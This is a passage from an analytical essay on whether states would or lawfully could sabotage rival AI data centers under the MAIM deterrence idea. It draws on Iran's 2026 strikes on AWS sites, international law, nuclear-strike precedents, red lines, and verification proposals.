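AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain later that month, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*. In early April Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon data center there (Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike. On July 21 the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain again, with cruise missiles. Nobody has confirmed the July claim, and BTW Media found no new impact on the AWS status page for Bahrain, where service was already down, so Iran's announcements are a poor guide to the damage.

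Amazon's statements are more informative, and they describe a slow recovery. At the end of April, the company expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, which are groups of data centers meant to fail independently. The Bahrain region was effectively offline, and AWS gave no date for its return, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). But AWS also said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

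The attacks therefore took buildings out of use for more than half a year without stopping most of the businesses that relied on them. A large training run would have been harder to move. But a single strike in peacetime may not close a building for as long. The fighting continued for months, and a company has little reason to rush new equipment into a building that may be hit again.

None of Iran's stated reasons had to do with stopping AI development. It first cited the data centers' support for enemy forces, then said in April that it was retaliating for assassinations and in July for an American attack on an unfinished nuclear plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Iran also threatened the $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates, which is much closer to the kind of target MAIM's supporters discuss,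 but it didn't carry out the threat, according to Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026). Because a war was already under way, the attacks don't show whether bombing a data center would start one.

### Customers, host countries and the attacker's own companies

Bombing an enrichment plant directly disrupts little ordinary business because the plant has few customers, while a cloud data center may have thousands. In 2021, a fire at one site in Strasbourg knocked out more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Moffet and Travers.

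Some of those customers may come from the attacker's own country. American companies keep data and run services in China, often through Chinese partners, while Chinese companies rent American chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Before a strike, each government would want to know which of its own companies it would cut off, but cloud providers don't publish which customers use which buildings.

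The country hosting an AI site may have no part in the dispute. Iraq, Syria and Iran built their nuclear plants on their own soil, where other countries bombed them, but AI companies build wherever they can get power, permits and money. Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain started an armed conflict with both countries, regardless of its quarrel with Amazon or the United States. By the same reasoning, if the United States bombed a site in Malaysia where a Chinese company rented chips, it would be attacking Malaysia.

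An attacker that wanted to hurt an American company without hitting the United States might still strike a site abroad. Brookings warns that if training clusters that are slow to replace were concentrated abroad, Washington might have to make new commitments to defend them. At present such strikes would delay American AI very little, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

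### Private owners decide about security

Nuclear regulators tell plant operators what kinds of attack their plants must withstand. AI companies mostly make that judgment themselves, and they sometimes share buildings with tenants they don't know. Lawfare suggests that regulators set minimum standards for access, staff screening and the hardware that enters a data center, but notes that American regulators have no jurisdiction overseas. It also says companies should at least find out who their neighbors are. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, recommends that governments learn about security incidents so that they can share declassified intelligence in return.

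Attackers may already have tested these defenses. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that Gladstone AI, the consultancy that wrote *America's Superintelligence Project*, heard of an attack on a component at one AI data center that would have shut down the whole facility for months if it had worked. The story is secondhand and doesn't name the company, so it is hard to judge. The incentive problem is clearer. A company will pay to prevent its own losses, but a government that believes its security depends on the project could lose far more.

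Private owners can also leave. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt campus in the Emirates, but by September 2026 it had signed no lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The plan dates from May 2025, so the war may not be the main reason it hadn't signed. If it is, the episode resembles France's failure to replace Osirak, except that Iraq had nowhere else to get a reactor and OpenAI can build in Texas. Frightening investors may keep AI out of a small country, but it would be much less effective against a large one with its own companies and capital.

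### Telling a dangerous training run from ordinary business

An attacker willing to accept all of this would still have to pick the right building. Electricity use may help identify it. Clancy and Naugle describe training as long, intensive computation with a fairly predictable power draw, and inference as more variable because it depends on user demand. Their supplementary material uses a forecast in which training servers are busy about 80 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for inference servers.

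This clue could help inspectors spot a large conventional training run, but a training run isn't necessarily dangerous. Developers also train models to write software, find drugs and recommend videos. The project that MAIM's supporters fear most, an intelligence recursion, would also rely heavily on inference, because thousands of copies of a finished model would be doing research. From outside, that could look like high customer demand for a company's coding agents. Clancy and Naugle add that inference for AI agents is approaching training in intensity, so even the difference in power use may be shrinking.

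Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence if few sites were dangerous. Suppose two of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's survey host a project worth attacking, and a spy agency's method identifies 90 percent of dangerous sites but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It would flag about ten sites on average, and more than eight of them would be ordinary businesses. An informant inside the company could be much more accurate, but nobody has a test for data centers comparable to measuring uranium enrichment.

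### The peacetime ban on force

Two bodies of international law apply to attacks on data centers. One governs whether a state may use force, and the other governs how it must fight once an armed conflict has begun. The first matters more for MAIM, which is mainly about states at peace with each other.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. The main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense against an armed attack. Many governments would extend self-defense to pre-empting an imminent attack, but few would extend it to preventing a more distant threat. Training a model is not an attack. A government might argue that a rival on the verge of superintelligence posed an imminent threat, but it would have to show that the rival meant to attack, and the existence of a powerful model doesn't prove that.

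The article also forbids threats of force, and the doctrine depends on them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if using force in a given case would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it would be illegal too. A nuclear power can say that it threatens retaliation only in self-defense, but a government would find that harder to argue if it announced that it would bomb any data center running an intelligence recursion.

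Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. Governments that have published their views mostly compare a cyberattack's effects with those of ordinary weapons. By that standard, code that set a data center on fire would probably count as force, but quietly spoiling a training run probably wouldn't. The quieter attack could still violate the victim's sovereignty, and the victim could respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that stop short of force. An attacker therefore has some legal reason to stay on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder.

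### Which data centers are lawful targets in war?

Under the principle of distinction, an attacker in wartime may aim only at military objectives. An object counts as one only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A commercial data center can meet both conditions. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) describes the case for treating one as a military objective as serious if the site is materially sustaining military intelligence, planning or AI-enabled targeting. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) stressed that the answer depends on the particular facility and moment.

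According to Just Security, a site is a lawful target only if the site itself is serving the military or is firmly expected to, so its owner's contract with an army isn't enough. Having once trained a model the military now uses isn't enough either. If the attacker is in doubt, it must treat the building as civilian, and it may not bomb the building to find out what was inside.

These rules fit badly with a strategy of stopping models before they are finished. While a company is training a general-purpose model, its military use may still be speculative. Once the army has adopted the model, the law would more readily allow a strike on the data centers that run it, but by then the weights may have been copied elsewhere. The legal case for attacking a training site would be strongest if a government ran the project and had announced a military purpose for it. A government that took over its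 AI companies to protect them could therefore make them easier to attack lawfully.

Even a strike on a military objective must be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian property may not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to a building with both civilian and military users:

- The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective if the attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest. Damage to a bank's servers inside it then doesn't count against the strike.
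- The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that damage and take feasible steps to limit it, perhaps by using a cyberattack instead of a missile.

On either view, Just Security explains, the attacker must weigh foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, such as those caused when a hospital loses a critical system. Difficulty accessing a bank account doesn't count by itself. Lawyers haven't settled how to treat lost data. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, sorts national positions on whether data are legally protected "objects" into restrictive and expansive ones.

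Moffet and Travers take a stricter view than Just Security. They think attacks on data centers are generally prohibited, because a missile can't hit only the military servers in a shared building, and that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes. Just Security says that outsiders know too little to judge definitively. But both agree that no public evidence shows any military was using the buildings Iran hit, and that the strikes were unlawful if none was or would be.

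Spreading work over many sites also affects proportionality. Just Security notes that destroying one data center brings little military advantage if the army has copies of its data elsewhere. The same should apply to a training run on 23 sites, where destroying one would remove about 4 percent of the compute. That small gain could justify only a little civilian harm. Hitting most of the sites would bring a much larger advantage but would also harm the customers of every site hit.

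### Why pressure on Iran had more legitimacy

Iran promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, and it accepted inspections. In 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, then imposed sanctions that December with the votes of Russia and China. On June 12, 2025, the day before Israel's bombing began, the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations.

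The rules provided a shared definition of the offense, inspectors who could document it and a reason for other countries to join in sanctions. They also let Iran's opponents present the use of force, however doubtful its legality, as a response to broken promises. But none of these decisions authorized anyone to bomb Iran, and in 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, had unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

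A state that sabotaged an AI project today would have no such rule to cite. No treaty forbids training a model of any size, and no international inspectorate checks what data centers do. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus, but it isn't binding and sets no limit on capabilities. The attacker would probably be training similar models itself. Neutral governments would see one country damaging another's property over lawful conduct and might well sympathize with the victim.

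The Security Council is unlikely to provide a legal basis for action against American or Chinese AI projects, because the United States and China, unlike Iran, can each veto any resolution against themselves. The two countries could still set a limit by treaty, and MAIM's proponents hope they will agree on red lines. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for airstrikes also presupposed an international ban, which makes it less radical in that respect than unilateral sabotage. A treaty wouldn't make bombing legal unless its members agreed to that too, but it would give sanctions and inspections the legal basis they now lack. Governments found those measures the easiest to support in Iran's case.

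### Separating training from everything else

Some of the danger to civilians comes from putting unrelated work in the same building, which owners could change. Moffet and Travers argue that states already have a duty to keep military computing physically separate from civilian data centers, much as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. Just Security describes the duty as limited to what is feasible and lists three ways to meet it: avoiding commercial data centers altogether, using separate facilities for classified military work, or at least staying out of buildings that hold health and banking data.

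Some governments already keep military computing separate from civilian computing. South Korea has a dedicated military data center, and when North Korea attacked it, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modules that work apart from its public cloud. But a military that separates its computing gives up access to the best technology. Israel has said that commercial clouds offer computing power and storage it couldn't get from state-owned facilities alone. It also stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off the unit responsible in 2025.

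For AI projects, the corresponding step would be to train models at remote sites used for nothing else. Distance is a minor obstacle because, as Brookings points out, training depends on location far less than inference, which works better close to users. A remote site would still need a large power supply, and its owner could not use the same chips to serve customers by day and do research at night.

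By a rough calculation, that flexibility could let a developer get a third more work from the same hardware. Suppose the developer divides its chips equally between training and inference, and that they are busy 80 and 40 percent of the time, as in the forecast above, for an average of 60 percent. Running research in the idle inference time until those chips were also 80 percent busy would raise the average to 80 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because some jobs need chips that are linked together for weeks, but few companies would willingly give up even a tenth of their compute.

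Separation would also remove a form of protection. A training site that serves no hospitals or banks is easier to attack lawfully, and an attack on it would cause less outrage, which is why Delaney lists remote siting among the measures for people who want MAIM to work. A government that wants to keep its AI lead has a reason to avoid separation. Moffet and Travers ask whether armies that share commercial clouds are using civilians as a digital shield, and the same question applies to a developer that runs its most feared project in a data center that also serves ordinary customers.

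Even a strike on an isolated training site might soon affect those customers. The developer could restart the training run on chips that had been serving them, so a hospital hundreds of miles away could lose its AI service.

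## Would the threat of sabotage restrain a nuclear-armed rival?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so if either sabotaged the other's AI project, it would risk retaliation from a nuclear-armed state. No attack that set back a nuclear program carried that risk, and governments that considered striking more dangerous targets usually held back.

### Strikes that governments decided against

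| Target | Who considered it | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Main reasons against | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Not yet | Limited benefit, incomplete intelligence, no Soviet help | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Yes, a few | Disputed, but probably American disapproval and the risk of a long war | Border talks, while China kept its arsenal |
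| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Unclear | A likely war that would devastate Seoul | A deal froze plutonium production for eight years |

The United States got fairly far in planning action against China's nuclear program. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options that included nuclear weapons, and the CIA planned covert action against the test site at Lop Nor. The National Security Archive (2001) recounts that Kennedy's aides had already discussed an attack with senior officials from Taiwan. American officials also asked whether Moscow would help, but the Soviets weren't interested.

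Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against a strike on China's nuclear facilities. One of his studies recommended keeping existing policy and relying on nuclear deterrence, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). A White House aide told Bundy that if the study was right, the United States had less reason to attack. In *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), Johnson doubted that American intelligence could find every important site, and thought even a successful strike would delay China's program by only a few years. By September 1964 the president's top advisers had provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. China tested its first bomb a month later, using uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts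 had expected.

In 1994, the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, and American commanders expected a war with hundreds of thousands of casualties. Conventional weapons were therefore enough to make a strike look too dangerous.

The Soviet threat against China in 1969 is the closest precedent, because China already had the bomb. After fighting broke out on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. Historians disagree about whether Moscow meant the threat. China agreed to border talks that fall, but it also carried out two nuclear tests in September, at the height of the crisis. The threat seems to have pushed China to negotiate over the border without restraining its weapons program.

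MAIM's supporters can reasonably reply that none of these governments thought its survival was at stake. Robert Johnson's main argument in 1964 was that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb, whereas MAIM is based on the assumption that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the lagging state. He gives an estimate for each premise, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

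| Premise | Estimate | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

Delaney gives 25 percent as the chance that this process slows AI development by at least six months. But his second premise already requires a six-month delay, so by his figures the chance of such a delay is 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then gives in. That leaves a 17 percent chance that China does serious damage and the United States carries on, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

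The total is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates, rising to 39 percent if each is ten points higher and falling to 15 percent if each is ten points lower. Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker, which he thinks fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the decisions.

His second premise also excludes the outcome in which deterrence works best. If the United States held back because it expected sabotage, China would never need to attack, and the premise would be false even though the threat had worked. The estimate therefore bears more on whether sabotage would force a leading country to stop than on whether the threat would keep it from starting.

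### Would China expect to lose everything?

The main objection to the first premise is that China would still have its nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A disarming first strike would have to work almost perfectly the first time, without ever having been tested under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, and would have limited power to coerce it.

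Delaney accepts that even an early superintelligence might struggle to disarm a nuclear power. But he points out that a superintelligence that escaped American control could threaten China too, and a nuclear arsenal might not deter it. Chinese leaders could also misjudge what American AI could do. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that when leaders decide whether to attack, their beliefs about AI matter more than its real effects.

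For now, Chinese leaders don't seem to hold the beliefs that MAIM requires. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as building the best model. Delaney still gives the premise a 70 percent chance of being true, because he expects the leaders' awareness to grow as AI improves.

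Convincing governments that AI will be powerful could be dangerous. The RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines what creates pressure for preventive military action. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, takes from it that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. AI experts therefore face an awkward choice about how strongly to warn governments. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military value of AGI, but notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to oversell it when they want investment.

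Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to stop the United States by force. An American official who uses them to justify a race can't consistently dismiss the risk of attack.

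### Would China attack?

Even a Chinese government frightened by American AI might fear American retaliation more. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings as evidence that a threat can deter without a precise red line, since no rival has taken down the American power grid. But if those warnings work, they should also deter China from the most damaging forms of sabotage.

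Small attacks would be safer for China. Mueller thinks there is certainly some level below which an attack would carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, though nobody knows exactly where that level is. But small attacks may achieve too little, unless one corrupts a training run without the developer noticing.

Delaney responds to the fear of escalation by arguing that governments take extraordinary risks to preserve their sovereignty. Mueller cites Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 as an example of a desperate state starting a disastrous war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either power going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. They make an exception for a rival about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if its AI were visibly and rapidly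 improving itself.

Mueller suggests that China might forgo sabotage, let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it can and try to put the technology to better use. The Soviet Union did something similar after 1945, when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. It responded with espionage and a crash program rather than an attack on American bomb plants. That precedent is some evidence that a rival would choose theft over sabotage, but it is an imperfect one, because AGI might help the United States develop a much better system every few months, which the bomb could not do.

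### Would the United States yield?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes the most direct objection to the third premise. A state that stops its AI program to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. The threat would still make the state spend on protection, and if it were tied to an intelligence recursion, it would also steer the state toward less dangerous methods. If the state ignored repeated warnings and hardened its project, its rivals would know more about its intentions. They also doubt that any state would race no matter the consequences once it expected such a response.

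A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to the leader, who must spend 20 to compete. Sabotage might end the bid, or only delay it and leave the leader half the prize. The table shows how likely sabotage must be in each case for the leader to do better by not racing.

| What the leader faces | If sabotage ends the bid | If sabotage leaves half the prize |
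|---|---|---|
| Holding back means losing everything | More than 80% | Never |
| Holding back preserves a limited program worth 40 | More than 40% | More than 80% |
| Holding back means losing everything, but sabotage also brings other losses of 50 | More than 53% | More than 80% |
| Both the limited program and the other losses | More than 27% | More than 40% |

Rehman and colleagues describe the situation in the first row. Hendrycks and Khoja would move the leader to the second row by threatening only the most dangerous kind of research. That is a good answer if the leader believes its limited program will be safe. But sabotage has usually delayed nuclear programs rather than ended them, so the right-hand column is more realistic. In that case, deterrence requires either very reliable sabotage or both a reward for restraint and a wider punishment.

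The Cuban missile crisis offers some support for that combination. In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba, and in October aerial photographs showed that it had done so. His advisers considered an air strike, but the Air Force couldn't promise to destroy every missile. Kennedy chose a blockade. The Soviets removed the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

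A nuclear-armed state did back down, but it got something in return and kept its own arsenal. An AI settlement would also need Chinese concessions. Delaney suggests that Washington could avoid looking weak by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. But he also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so American officials might think it was bluffing.

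Mazarr doubts the threat for a more practical reason, which is that he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM. But a public threat would give the rival's military another reason to prepare for an attack, so MAIM reduces the total danger only if clearer warnings prevent more mistakes than those preparations cause.

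### Where would the red line be?

Uranium enrichment can support a fairly precise red line. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent, and inspectors could test for a breach. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a different line at the United Nations, warning that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran kept its stock of 20-percent-enriched uranium gas below that amount, partly by turning some of it into reactor fuel.

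Even so, a measurable limit didn't prevent gradual progress. Iran kept installing centrifuges while staying below Netanyahu's limit. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 percent, and Israel didn't start its bombing campaign for another four years.

Wildeford and Delaney expect this problem, which they call salami slicing, to be worse in AI because no single step toward superintelligence stands out. Suppose China would rather fight than let the United States reach superintelligence, but would tolerate any one model only slightly better than the last. If the United States took small enough steps, China might never find one worth going to war over.

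Fully automated AI research is the best red line that MAIM's supporters have proposed, but it is still blurred. OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success on one class of research task between March and October 2026, and there was no single day in those months when assistance became automation. Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as fully autonomous, so a developer could keep a few people to approve the agents' decisions and claim that it had not crossed the line. Rivals could instead set a numerical limit, such as one on the share of research decisions that people make, but they would need access to the developer's records to check it.

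Outsiders would also struggle to measure the speed of research. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much the company's research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service might steal documents that METR never saw, but it would have to interpret them without the staff's help and allow for deception.

Drawing the line at full automation may also leave too little time to act. Suppose a government needs two months to detect a recursion, one to confirm the intelligence and decide what to do, and another for its sabotage to take effect. That would leave eight months to spare if superintelligence were a year away, but if it were three months away, the attack would fail even if everything went to plan. Mazarr points out that this gives the leader a reason to hurry, because a superintelligence finished in time might help defeat the attack.

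Hendrycks and Khoja say that states could use transparency and verification to agree on earlier limits. They also see some ambiguity as useful, since a rival that doesn't know exactly where the limit is may stay well away from it. Delaney compares this to Russian aircraft, which fly more cautiously near NATO territory than they would if NATO never responded. But a pilot can easily turn back, whereas an AI company that stays far from an unclear limit loses ground to its competitors. The company will want to know where the limit is before it stops, and telling it would remove the ambiguity.

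### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Several researchers who reject MAIM would rather make sabotage less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to help the country avoid disaster and keep its options open however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

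Resilience has an advantage over threats because a country can build backup sites and repair capacity without first agreeing on a red line or convincing a rival that it would start a war. Mueller notes that most measures to protect an AI industry add little offensive military power, so they should alarm rivals less than new weapons would. But they cost money up front, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. He also notes that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if each attempt takes substantial resources. A spy agency that can attempt a hundred cyberattacks with few resources may accept that ninety-nine will fail.

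Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, gather better intelligence about AI risks, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their societies for accidents and misuse. In his view, MAIM gets the logic of MAD backwards by making first strikes part of the system.

Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly and over a long period. If it does, neither country will face a moment when it must attack or submit. He admits that a single, profound threshold could change this, and the AI Futures Project expects something close to one within about a year. Parts of his plan also conflict. He suggests that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each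 government would know less about the other, which could revive the fear he wants to reduce.

Resilience mostly prevents a single attack or accident from becoming a national emergency if the competition is gradual, but it could provoke larger attacks in a decisive race. The case for resilience is therefore strongest if Mazarr is right about the pace of AI, and MAIM is more attractive if he is wrong.

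### Promising not to use the advantage

A lagging state has less reason to attack if it believes the leader will leave it alone. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI gave it the means.

They identify two problems with promises of restraint. First, the penalty for breaking a promise may look trivial to a country that has since become far more powerful. A trillion-dollar penalty might deter the United States now, but not after AI had multiplied its wealth. Second, intentions change. A president who sincerely wanted restraint could lose an election, or could want something different once domination became possible.

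Spending money to show good faith would not solve either problem, because an aggressive government would gladly pay the same amount to avoid an attack, then exploit its advantage later. Patell and Guest consider costs that depend on later behavior more promising. For example, the United States could place many AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This would work only if the chips were valuable enough to matter and the United States couldn't take them back by force.

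They also suggest less dramatic measures. Developers could train American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. None of these would reassure a government that was certain both that the United States would gain overwhelming power and that it wanted to use that power. But China is unlikely to be certain of either, which makes it easier to reassure.

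Suppose Chinese leaders would risk war only if they saw more than a 10 percent chance of American domination. They think there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligence could make domination possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first by a wide enough margin, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use its power against China. Multiplied together, these give a 12.5 percent chance of domination, enough for them to risk war. If American reassurance lowered the last figure to 35 percent, the total would fall to just under 9 percent. But if the first two were certain, reassurance would have to do far more, lowering the last figure below 10 percent.

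This kind of restraint doesn't address the fear that the United States might lose control of its AI. A rival worried about that would want limits on the research itself.

### Agreements that each side can check

An agreement to limit dangerous research would address both fears, but each side would need evidence that the other was complying. Patell and Guest divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to establish what known AI systems could do and rule out powerful undeclared ones. The second task might require tracking large amounts of compute throughout a country.

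Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, expect traditional arms control to fail because inspectors who saw enough to tell military AI from civilian AI might also see trade secrets and military weaknesses. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, perhaps through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. Such a cartel would make some weapons easier to monitor but would do little to limit a recursion inside a civilian company.

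Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop violations, and that states will not hurry to build verification systems without pressure. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one supports MAIM, because it would allow a pause if governments later decided they needed one. States could also enforce an agreement by cutting off a violator's chip supply or imposing sanctions, with less risk of war than sabotage.

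The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows the risk of relying on verification alone. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's main limits. The United States still withdrew in 2018, after a change of president, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. An AI agreement would need to survive changes of US president as well as cheating in secret data centers.
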